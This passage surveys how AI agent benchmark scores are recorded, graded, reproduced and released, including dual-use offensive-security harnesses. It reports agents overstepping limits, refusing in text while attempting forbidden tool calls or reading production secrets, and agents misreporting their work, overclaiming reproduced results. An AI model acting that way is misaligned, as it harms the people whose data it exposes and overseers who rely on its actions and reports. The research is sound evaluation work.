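The bundle starts with the run record, which holds the task, the state of the environment, every message and tool call, the results, the files, the timing and the final status. In the format Masters and colleagues propose, a correction to a status appears as a new row, so the earlier entry remains visible. A crash also changes the status, so it adds a row to the record and the run does not go missing.

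A view is the part of the record that one analysis uses. An evaluator needs only the task identifiers and the grader's verdicts to compute the calendar agent's score. A researcher studying the checker needs the text it received, its replies and the results of the hidden tests.

The reporting rule then turns the viewed runs into a score. With runs $R_1, \dots, R_n$, a view $v$ and a reporting rule $\rho$,

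$$\text{score} = \rho\big(v(R_1), \dots, v(R_n)\big)$$

Two published scores can differ because the runs, the view or the scoring rule differ, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone. The scoring rule includes the grader, the treatment of failed runs and the method of averaging.

A drops manifest lists what the score leaves out, such as unread fields and excluded runs. ERGON, Masters and colleagues' software, generates part of this list automatically by logging every field the scoring script opens. Whoever writes the script still has to declare losses of meaning, such as the score ignoring how long each action took.

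Finally, a label shows how much of the record is available, and the card gives the reason for any omission, such as privacy or licensing.

| Label | What readers receive |
|---|---|
| Full trace | The whole record |
| Redacted trace | The record with some fields or rows removed |
| Gated trace | The record, on conditions of access |
| Derived view | Only the fields or results extracted for an analysis |
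| Metadata-only record | A description of the runs without their content |

### Ten crashed runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 45, fails 45, and crashes on the other 10. If crashes count as failures, its score is

$$\frac{45}{100} = 45\%$$

If the evaluator drops the crashed runs, it is

$$\frac{45}{100 - 10} = 50\%$$

A rival that solves 48 tasks without a crash would rank first under the first rule and second under the other.

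How to score a crashed run depends on what caused the crash. If the test machine failed before the agent did anything, the crash is not evidence about the agent. If the agent started a process that used up all the memory, its users would have the same problem, so the run should probably count as a failure. Readers can tell these cases apart if the run record includes the time and cause of each crash.

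Some evaluators state their rule. *Coati* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, excluded and reran any episode in which the environment failed before the agent acted, and applied this rule to every agent. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark of structural engineering work, is stricter. It records missing results as "unavailable" rather than as failures, but still counts a run as unsuccessful if a required result is unavailable. Either rule is workable if readers know about it. Publishing the three counts of 45, 45 and 10 lets readers apply the rule they prefer.

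### An audit of 50 repositories

Masters and colleagues studied 50 popular repositories that run, score or train agents and models. They read each repository's code at a fixed commit from April 2026 to see what happens when a model call fails, a judge's reply is unreadable or the environment breaks. None of the 50 reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

| What the code does with failures | Entries | Example |
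|---|---|---|
| Lets them change the headline score without notice | 11 | FastChat |
| Drops or absorbs them with no visible count | 31 | WebArena |
| Logs them, but shows no count beside the score | 9 | Inspect AI |
| Reports them beside the score | 0 | |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository, simple-evals, handles failures differently in two of its tests.

FastChat, which scores chatbots with a language model as judge, gives an answer a rating of −1 when it can't find a score in the judge's reply, and leaves those answers out of the average. If this happens more often for one chatbot than another, their averages cover different sets of questions. Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, came closest to good practice. By default it raises an error when a task fails, but evaluators often turn this setting off, and the framework then continues without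 counting failures by type.

The same crash can lead to different results on one benchmark. According to Masters and colleagues' reading of the code, if a container times out during the tests for a SWE-bench task, the official runner counts the task as a failure, while a training library called Verifiers retries and may record a pass. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent can leave the task out of the submission, which lowers the total number of tasks by one.

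Masters and colleagues did not pick the 50 repositories at random. They chose ones whose own code computes a publishable number and left out collections of stored runs. They assigned the grades themselves, but released links to the exact lines so that others can check the grades. The finding concerns what the software does by default, and an evaluator can still publish the counts by hand. Cartagena and Teixeira did this in their tool-safety study, reporting that they planned 17,496 runs, removed 76 with errors and analysed 17,420.

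### Thirty-seven discrepancies

The audit also catalogued 37 reporting discrepancies: 22 about task success, 9 about costs or token counts, and 6 about timing. In one, two ways of counting cached text, which the provider has stored from an earlier call, gave 130,213 and 260,421 tokens for the same request. In another, SWE-agent adds up the cost of every attempt when it retries a task, while mini-SWE-agent counts only the last.

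The catalogue is weaker evidence about scores than its size suggests. Only 5 of its 37 cases reinterpret the same output by the paper's own classification, although the abstract describes all 37 as having fixed evidence. Four of those five concern tokens or costs. The fifth is a 15.6-point gap between SWE-agent and Agentless, which submitted different patches, so most of the gap is not due to reporting. The largest difference in the catalogue, up to 24.6 points, comes from changing the prompt template, which changes the model's input as well as the scoring.

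### The same outputs under different rules

The re-grading experiments are a better test, because Masters and colleagues kept the stored outputs fixed and changed only the reporting rule.

| Benchmark | Choice that changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programs | Test driver or answer extraction | 0.6 points |
| GPQA, science questions | Test driver or answer extraction | 1.0 point |
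| BrowseComp, web research | Rule-based grader or language-model judge | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Missing patches fail or drop out | Gap between two agents falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| τ-bench | Grade the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points, and two models swap ranks |
| MLE-bench | Pass means above the median or a gold medal | 34.2% or 13.3% |

The SWE-bench row compares SWE-agent with Agentless, both using the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Dropping those tasks raises SWE-agent's score more, which narrows the gap by 2.3 points, but Agentless still leads.

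On τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap ranks depending on the grader. One type of grader checks whether the agent left the database in the right state, while the others check its tool calls as a sequence or a set. An agent that made an unnecessary lookup but reached the right state could pass the first check and fail another. A reader who saw only one leaderboard might conclude that one model was simply better at the tasks.

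The largest change, 20.9 points on MLE-bench, is also the easiest to explain. The agents enter past competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Beating the median competitor is much easier than winning gold, so there is no reason to expect the two percentages to match. It would be a mistake to put both in one table under the heading "pass rate".

Masters and colleagues needed archives that at least two existing rules could score, so these effects are not estimates for a typical benchmark. An evaluator who publishes the records and the rule can still choose the more flattering definition, but readers can then compute the result under the other one.

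### New findings in old runs

Masters and colleagues also reanalysed four earlier releases. The first was Cartagena and Teixeira's tool-safety data, in which agents received requests for forbidden actions such as exporting patient records. Of 4,855 written replies that counted as safe, 1,002 (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, the agent refused the request in its text while trying to carry it out with its tools.

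This combination was already the main subject of the original paper, although Masters and colleagues describe the analysis as new. Cartagena and Teixeira named their benchmark's central metric, GAP, after it and reported the metric for each model. The share of text refusals with a forbidden call was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the system prompt stressed safety, and 79.3% for GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged tool use. The 20.6% is an average over these conditions, so it would change with a different mix of models and prompts.

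The original study has a better example of what records add to a score. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. The tool-call records showed that Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's lead therefore came mostly from using tools less often, which readers could not have learned from the 80% figure alone.

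Two of the other reanalyses compared the amount of work in successful and failed runs. In MAESTRO, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586. In logs from COPRA, a theorem-proving agent, attempts of two or three steps succeeded 27.4% of the time, and attempts of four to seven steps succeeded 7.6% of the time. Masters and colleagues rightly treat these as associations. A hard theorem can cause both a long search and a failure, so the figures don't show that a shorter search would have helped.

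The fourth release allowed a fairer comparison because an agent had attempted the same 20 crosswords with and without pruning, which abandons unpromising lines of search. With pruning, it tried an average of about 29 distinct actions instead of 49, and its average reward rose from 0.32 to 0.44. Differences in puzzle difficulty can't explain this result, though 20 puzzles is a small sample.

Missing material limited what these reanalyses could find. COPRA's logs omit the failed branches of each search, and the crossword logs omit some of the judgements that led the agent to prune. Even so, these releases were among the more detailed, since most of the public releases that Masters and colleagues considered preserve only final outputs.

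### Whether the records support the score

Even a complete transcript may not show whether the agent succeeded. For example, a phone agent can report that it has deleted a recipe, but a reader can't verify this unless someone saved the phone's state afterwards.

Gao and Zhou measured this problem on five benchmarks in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (2026). They used a checklist for each case, based on the benchmark's own definition of success, and compared it with the stored material. Each completed run was then an "Evidence Pass", an "Evidence Fail" or an "Unknown". With $P$ passes and $U$ unknowns among $N$ runs, the records support any score $s$ in the range

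$$\frac{P}{N} \le s \le \frac{P + U}{N}$$

If the run records show that 45 of 100 runs succeeded and leave 10 undecided, the score could be anywhere from 45% to 55%.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Supported range | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, phone tasks | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo, useful work under attack | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-retail, customer service | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
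| MiniWoB, small web tasks | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| AppWorld, tasks across apps | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |

AndroidWorld's reported score falls within the range its run records support, so it may be correct, but half of the runs can't be decided because the records omit the phone's state. The tau3-retail records are enough to decide nearly every case, and the reported score is 6 points above the highest value they support. Gao and Zhou attribute this gap to a grader that can accept a run even if a required action failed. The sample contained 41 cases for AndroidWorld and 100 for each of the other benchmarks, and a different checklist could shift the ranges.

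Evaluators can avoid many unknowns by recording more than the agent's own account. *Claw-Eval* (2026) bases its scores on the agent's transcript, the logs of the services the agent contacted, and a snapshot of the environment after the run. Screenshots also matter when agents use a graphical screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) removed the screenshots from stored runs and had two AI judges assess the runs again. One judge changed 12 verdicts and the other 13, and each found only about half as many cases where the benchmark had marked correct work as failed than with screenshots. Saved screenshots are even more useful for live websites, which can change after the run. The judge in *EVIDENT* (2026) therefore never revisits the site and uses only what the agent saw.

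*Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) sets a stricter rule that a reader must be able to observe and reproduce every action from the recorded run alone. Its agents answer questions about a company's security settings, such as which former employees still have access to its cloud accounts. The rule is easier to satisfy because an agent has just two tools, one that describes the database and one that runs a query. Each task gets its own copy of a frozen database. The archive stores every step, call and result in order, along with the software and data versions.

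The current software doesn't fully meet this standard. It stores the inputs needed to reconstruct the prompt instead of the exact prompt, shortens very large tool outputs, and can't yet re-score a stored run automatically. The shortening matters less here than it would elsewhere, because someone with the same frozen database can rerun the recorded query.

### What the records leave out

Some models return their answers and tool calls without their reasoning. Cartagena and Teixeira wanted to count the runs in which a model recognised a risk and went ahead anyway, but only two of their six models returned any reasoning to search. In one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it, resolved to follow proper security practices, and then tried to read four production secrets. If Claude's reasoning had been hidden, the record would contain only the attempts to read the secrets.

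Visible reasoning isn't always reliable either. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written explanations systematically misrepresented how they had reached their answers. A record may therefore show that an answer is correct without showing what information produced it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) draws this distinction, which matters when an agent may have found a leaked answer.

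Changes on the provider's side are invisible unless the provider announces them. If a rerun goes differently, comparing the two run records can show the first step where the runs diverged, but not whether the cause was chance or a change to the provider's servers. StructureClaw's documentation warns that exact reruns depend on how the provider's model behaves.

A record also covers only the path the agent took. The Coati researchers held every agent to AndroidWorld's official budget, which is about ten steps for a simple task, although some rival agents' released settings allow up to roughly 120. Most of the rivals' failed runs hit the limit. Their records can show how far each agent got, but only rerunning the harnesses with a higher limit would show how many of those tasks the agents could have finished.

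## How closely can a released harness reproduce a score?

If another team downloads everything listed on the calendar agent's card and reruns it, the new score will probably not be exactly 62.0%. How much that matters depends on the team's goal, which may be to check the arithmetic, confirm that the released code is the code that ran, measure the agent again, or test whether the finding holds in software that someone else wrote.

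### Four kinds of reproduction

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computing research, defines three terms in *Artifact Review and Badging*. A result is repeatable if researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. It is reproducible if an independent group gets the same result with the original artifacts, such as the software and data, and replicable if the group gets it with artifacts it built entirely itself. Older computing papers may use the last two terms the other way round, because ACM swapped them to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020).

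A reproduced score need not match the original exactly. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), since superseded, asked for results to agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, with no difference that would change the paper's main claims.

For agents, it helps to separate four achievements.

| Achievement | What it requires | What agreement shows | Closest ACM term |
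|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | Run records, grader and reporting rule | The published number follows from the published runs | Reproducibility, for the scoring only |
| Replay a run | Harness, environment and stored model replies | The released harness does what the record contains | Reproducibility, for the harness code only |
| Run the agent afresh | Harness, environment and access to the model | The agent still performs at about this level | Repeatability for the original team, reproducibility for another |
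| Test the claim in a different harness | A harness written independently | The claim does not depend on one implementation | Replicability |

Recomputing the calendar agent's score requires no new model calls and should give exactly 186 passes in 300 attempts. A replay runs the harness and its tools again but uses stored replies in place of model calls. If a request to the model differs from the corresponding one in the record, the released code or the environment differs from what originally ran. A fresh run calls the model again, so the replies can vary.

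A second team using a different harness can test only some of a paper's claims. It could test a broad claim, such as "adding a checker raises the score", with its own planner, worker and checker. But "this agent scores 62%" is a claim about one harness, so a different score from another harness would not contradict it.

Read literally, ACM's definition of reproducibility covers a team that only recomputes the score from stored runs. Readers who are told only that someone "reproduced" an agent's score therefore can't tell whether anyone ran the agent again.

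### Exact replay with execution lineage

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose a harness design called execution lineage that makes replay routine. It represents the work as a directed acyclic graph, whose arrows never lead back to an earlier step. Each node publishes a stored output and can read only the outputs of its declared dependencies.

The software gives every execution of a node $v$ an identity:

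$$k_v = h\big(\sigma_v,\ x_v,\ \{k_u : u \in \text{pred}(v)\}\big)$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is the node's specification, $x_v$ is a hash of its inputs, and the last term contains the identities of the nodes directly before node $v$. The function $h$ combines these into one fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches a stored execution, the software restores the stored output without calling the model. Otherwise, the node and every node that depends on it run again. Other branches keep their stored outputs.

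To fit this design, the calendar agent's worker and checker would have to share one node, as in Prompt Flow. Editing the checker's prompt would restore the stored plan and rerun that node. Editing the planner's prompt would rerun both nodes. If the final grading were also a node, an evaluator could fix the grader and rescore the old runs without running the agent again.

Rosen and Rosen, who work at the company ThruWire, tested the design on a policy memo about expanding telehealth. They compared the design with two loops that received the old memo and the current source material and wrote an updated memo. One loop was also told what had changed. Each system made two updates, three times each, using GPT-5.2.

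The first update concerned staff recruitment, which had no bearing on the memo, so the memo should have stayed unchanged. The graph system preserved it exactly in all three runs, while both loops rewrote it every time. The loop that was told what had changed added recruitment material to the memo in all three runs, and the other loop did so in two. The graph system used 382 input tokens, compared with about 11,700 for each loop.

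The second update added a budget constraint to an intermediate document. All three systems put the constraint into the final memo, but only the graph system kept the memo fully consistent with the intermediate documents, scoring 1.0 for consistency against 0.5 for each loop. The graph system took 74 seconds, compared with 39 and 31 for the loops, because it rewrote two documents in sequence.

The exact preservation in the first test follows almost directly from the design, because the graph system had a list of dependencies that the loops lacked, and restoring a stored file leaves it unchanged. Rosen and Rosen describe the work as a study of a mechanism and acknowledge that a loop with better state tracking might close some of the gap. The tests show that the mechanism works when someone has specified the dependencies correctly, but two tasks with three repeats are too few to show how often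 the design would help elsewhere.

Replay cannot show that a fresh run would produce the same result. If an agent solves a task one time in ten and the stored run is a success, replay will return that success every time because it doesn't call the model again. Rosen and Rosen's definition of determinism also assumes a fixed model and fixed tool outputs. If the node's specification uses an alias for a hosted model and the provider updates the model, the fingerprint may stay the same, and the software would then restore an output that the current model might never produce.

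### How much does an unchanged agent vary?

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran three open-weight models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model-harness pair ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for 60,000 attempts in total. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

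Setting the temperature to zero, which evaluators may do for reproducibility, did not make the scores more stable. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Temperature zero also lowered the average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in the simpler harness.

Small differences early in a run can determine its outcome. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later inserted code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

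A rerun can come close to the published average but get different results on many of the tasks, as Liu and Han's reruns of hard coding tasks did. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, five runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point quality index, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

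Bjarnason and colleagues used harnesses that never shorten the history, and they studied only one benchmark. Summarising old steps adds another model call whose output can vary, so a harness that does this might be less stable. Their best configuration solved about 64% of the tasks. An agent that solves nearly all of them would probably vary less, because few tasks would have uncertain outcomes.

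### Numerical differences in model serving

Identical inputs can give different replies even with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. With four digits of precision, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this kind of difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text.

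Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as a primary reason that hosted models give different replies to the same request. Specially written software can make the outputs identical, but this has drawbacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy decoding gave different results across GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes, and that 32-bit arithmetic reduced the differences considerably.

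The inference engine can have a larger effect. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models in five engines and in a reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same, used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.5% in the reference implementation and 61.9% in the Ollama engine.

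That gap of 16.6 points is the largest of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The median gap between the best and worst engine, calculated from the published scores, is 3.3 points. Some of the differences came from default settings that a user could correct, and others from numerical drift. When processing one request at a time, several engines each gave exactly the same mathematics, science and coding scores across repeated runs. A reader who has the weights can therefore often get repeatable answers on one machine but still miss the published score because the original evaluation used a different engine.

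These benchmarks require a single answer. An agent makes many calls, so it has more opportunities to diverge, but it can also detect a mistake and recover. The engine's effect on an agent's score could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect Pape and colleagues measured.

### Websites, packages and retired models

Some causes of variation are outside both the harness and the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous tasks, tool errors and delays in the environment among them. An agent that searches the live web may find that a page has changed since the original run, or a site may block the agent. A frozen copy of the website removes this variation, but the benchmark then tests the agent on a snapshot instead of the live site.

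A container image fixes the software on the machine at the start of a run, but not what the agent downloads during it. If the calendar agent installs a date library without naming a version, it gets whichever version is current that day. An evaluator can prevent this by blocking the network or providing a stored copy of the package index.

Hosted models pose a harder problem because providers update them and eventually retire them. Once a model is retired, outsiders can still recompute the score and replay stored runs, but they can't run the same agent again. Putting a successor model into the released harness would test a different agent. Anyone who has kept the files for an open-weight model can still run it if they can also recreate a suitable inference engine.

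### Does 49% contradict 55%?

Suppose an evaluator publishes a score of 55% on 100 tasks, and a second team gets 49% on 100 other tasks from the same source. For two independent percentages $p_1$ and $p_2$, each based on $n$ tasks, the 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.49 \times 0.51}{100}} \approx 0.138$$

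The observed drop is 6 points with a margin of about 14, so the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 20. The rerun is consistent with the published score but too imprecise to confirm it closely.

Much of this margin allows for the chance that one team drew easier tasks. Running both evaluations on the same tasks removes that part. To see how much this helps, suppose the agent is unchanged. It always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 30 half the time, so its expected score is 55%.

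Let $p_i$ be its chance of solving task $i$. The variation between attempts at the same task is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$:

$$W = 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.075$$

The variation in difficulty between tasks is the variance of $p_i$:

$$B = 0.4 \times 1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.5^2 - 0.55^2 = 0.1725$$

If each team makes $k$ attempts per task, the margins are

$$\text{separate tasks: } 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{k}\right)} \qquad \text{same tasks: } 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \cdot \frac{W}{k}}$$

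| Attempts per task by each team | Separate tasks | Same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 5 | 12.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 11.8 points | 2.4 points |

A 6-point gap between single runs on the same tasks could still be due to chance. The same gap between averages of five runs would be good evidence that something had changed, but it wouldn't show what. If the two scores come from different sets of tasks, extra runs hardly help, because they don't reduce the difference in difficulty between the sets.

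The original evaluator's number of attempts also limits what a later team can learn. In this example, if the published score comes from one run, the later team cannot reduce the margin below 5.4 points, however many times it repeats its own evaluation. Repeated attempts on the same tasks also provide little information about performance on other tasks, so a broader claim requires more tasks as well.

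Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a comparison needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs and a true difference of $\delta$, the usual formula for the number of runs per agent is

$$m \approx 2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points on a 500-task benchmark, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. With 100 similar tasks, the variance and the number of runs needed would both be about five times as large.

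### Can agents reproduce published results?

Salunkhe and colleagues tested how the material released with a paper affects reproduction of its results. Their benchmark, RECLAIM, contains 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. The papers' results are not limited to agent scores, but the test includes both running the authors' software and rebuilding it from a description.

For each paper, the researchers chose one result that supports the central claim, usually the one that needs the least compute. They set the target value, the tolerance and a limit on GPU time before any agent started. In one task, the agent has to train an image classifier to about the 79.42% accuracy that the paper reports. The agent receives the paper and whatever its authors released, and has to install the software and plan the experiment itself.

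Four models each attempted every paper once in the same thin harness. The papers fall into three tiers according to what the authors released.

| Tier | Released material | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and model weights | 34 | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code, but public data | 33 | 15% |

The Run tier is close to what ACM calls reproducibility. The Reimplement tier is close to what ACM calls replicability, although the agents still used public datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best in the first two tiers, and Muse Spark 1.2 did best in the third. Of the 400 combinations of agent and paper, 73 succeeded.

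Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, audited the runs. It was instructed to treat the agent's final report as unverified and trace each number to the command that produced it. It could recompute a metric from saved outputs but did not repeat the experiment. An agent that copied the target number from the paper scored zero. Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's "reproduced" verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

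This check was necessary because the agents' own reports were unreliable. The agents reported 128 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes and had 10 confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, with 19 successes reported and 27 confirmed. Salunkhe and colleagues released the run bundles so that others can repeat the grading, but the team notes that a new run would not follow the same steps.

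Missing code seems to matter more than missing weights. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 41% in the Run tier to 12% in the Reimplement tier, a statistically clear difference. Its drop from 41% in the Run tier to 27% in the Retrain tier could be due to chance, and the other three agents' rates in those two tiers were within nine points of each other. Without code, agents often implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This was the main failure in 63 of the 400 runs, 38 of them in the Reimplement tier.

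The comparison does not isolate the effect of releasing code, because the tiers contain different papers. Authors who publish code may describe their methods better, or their experiments may be easier to run. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training. A stronger test would give an agent the same paper with and without its code.

Even with a complete release, the best agent failed on 59% of papers. Some agents ran the wrong released model or dataset. For seven papers, a setting in the released configuration differed from the one in the paper. Several builds failed because a package had no version for the test cluster's processors. Unsuccessful runs used an average of only 29% of their budget, so lack of computing time was rarely the obstacle.

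In 76 runs, the agent carried out a faithful version of the experiment and still missed the target. Nobody repeated those experiments by hand on the same machines, so the cause could be an agent's mistake, chance, different hardware or an error in the paper.

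## Does publishing a harness help attackers?

The files that let a second team rerun an agent also let anyone else run it. This hardly matters for the calendar agent, but some evaluations measure whether an agent can break into computer systems, and anyone who downloads one of their harnesses can use it against a system whose owner never agreed to a test. Security researchers call such software dual-use because penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, need much the same tools as criminals. Harnesses for other sensitive work, such as biology, raise similar worries, but the best-documented cases concern computer security.

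A harness can also become more dangerous after its release. Happe, Cito and Wachter point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) that users can swap in a newer model without the original author's help or consent. One of their examples is Cochise, a research harness for penetration testing that Happe and Cito built. Its reported success improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared around November 2025. A harness that its author tested with weak models and judged harmless could therefore be dangerous a year later.

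### What a release adds to an attacker's options

An attacker who can't get one particular harness may write one, buy one or download another. The added risk from a release therefore depends on a difference:

$$\Delta = S(m, h_{\text{released}}) - S(m, h_{\text{alternative}})$$

Here $S$ is the attacker's chance of success with model $m$ and a given harness, and $h_{\text{alternative}}$ is the best harness the attacker could have used otherwise.

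Suppose that, with today's model, an attacker succeeds against 4% of targets using the released harness and 3% using the alternative. A new model raises these rates to 60% and 58%. The released harness is now 15 times as effective, but it adds only 2 percentage points over the alternative. If the new model had raised the alternative's rate only to 40%, the release would add 20 points. The Cochise result covers only the success rate with the released harness, so it shows how dangerous an old harness can become but not how much its publication contributed.

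The difference $\Delta$ also varies between attackers. Cochise has about 630 lines of Python, according to *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026). An experienced programmer could write something comparable, so the release mostly saves them time. Someone who can't program has worse alternatives and may gain much more. Happe and colleagues expect this group to grow, because pay-per-use models and AI-written code have lowered the skill and money an attack requires. A small advantage for thousands of people could do more harm than a large one for a few experts.

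A better harness can help in this field. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* cites a system, CHECKMATE, that improved success by more than 20% and cut costs by more than half without changing the model. But some parts of a harness are more valuable to an attacker than others.

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared five ways of organising agents in 600 runs, using the same prompts and tools. The targets were 20 small programs, each with one deliberate weakness. A run counted as a success if the agent named the right weakness and a separate check confirmed it. Success rates ranged from 36.7% to 64.2%, and a plain single agent reached 50.8%.

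The best design ran three copies of the single agent independently and kept the strongest result. Each run cost about three times as much as a single-agent run, according to the published figures. Its lead seems to come mainly from the extra attempts, so someone with the simple harness could get a similar effect by running it three times. Two designs that were more elaborate did worse than the single agent.

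The lead was 20 points when the agents could not see the target's source code, as is usual for an outside attacker, and about 7 points when they could. Publishing the arrangement of agents seems to give attackers little help in this case. The experiment can't show how much the prompts and tools help, because all five designs used the same ones.

### How researchers have handled release

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) audited 54 papers that introduce agents for penetration testing. The revised version covers papers from 2023 to 2026. The researchers found 35 of them in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and the other 19 by following citations of two early papers. Happe scored each paper against a written codebook, two language models scored them separately, and both researchers reviewed every conflict.

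Thirty-one papers (57%) recognised that someone could misuse the work. Only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, which Happe and Cito define as disclosing a vulnerability or a way around a model's safeguards, restricting access to the agent, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including generic advice, such as system hardening, raises the figure to 17 (33%). Most papers (91%) described precautions for controlling the experiment, such as running the agent on an isolated machine. These precautions protect bystanders during the research, but a later user can leave them out.

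| What the paper did with its agent | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released the source code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed the offensive prompts but released no code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or gated the code for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention availability | 23 | 43% |

The last row is hard to interpret because code that a paper doesn't mention may be private or in a repository that the text doesn't cite. The papers that released code or prompts recognised dual use more often than the others (70% against 44%), and more of them offered at least generic countermeasures (41% against 26%). But only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that future models would make their agents more useful to attackers, which is the risk that Cochise illustrates.

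The audit covers papers whose main contribution is an offensive agent and excludes benchmarks and capability evaluations, so it applies to evaluation papers only by analogy. An evaluator may have less interest in building a strong agent but more need to release the harness, since readers can't check the score without it. The audit also measures only what papers report, and some authors may have taken precautions they didn't write down.

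The comparison by David and Gervais is closer to an evaluation, and it shows how the two aims can conflict within one paper. In one appendix, they call for "strict access control" over any release of offensive agents. But they also announce a public repository with their code, prompts and targets, and they print the prompts in another appendix. The targets are harmless because they are toy programs of 15 to 44 lines that run on the researcher's own computer, but the harness doesn't depend on them.

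### Conference rules on ethics and artifacts

Happe and Cito also compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. All six reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, but their requirements differ.

| Conference | Ethics section | Benefits and harms | Mitigations | Dual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | None |
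| IEEE EuroS&P | None | Required | None | None |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | None |
| ACM AsiaCCS | None | None | None | None |

"Conditional" means that the conference encourages the item or requires it only in some cases. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Authors must identify the people the work affects, weigh the harms and explain their decision to go ahead. They must also list mitigations or, if they have none, the remaining risks, so a paper could satisfy the rule by describing a danger without mitigating it.

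Several of these conferences also expect coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a vendor about a flaw and wait for a repair before publishing. This works well for a program that attacks one flaw, but Happe and colleagues argue that it is practically impossible for a general harness, because there is no single vendor to warn or repair to wait for. In the audit, only one of the 54 papers had found a new vulnerability, and its authors disclosed it. The other 53 had found none, so coordinated disclosure didn't apply to them.

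Rules on sharing artifacts, by contrast, favor publication. USENIX Security made sharing the default in an open science policy introduced for its 2025 conference, and it asks authors to justify anything they withhold. A researcher who builds an offensive harness then has to provide what others need to check the results and also limit the harm from providing it. Both rules allow for explanations and exceptions, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither sets a threshold for when a harness is too dangerous to publish.

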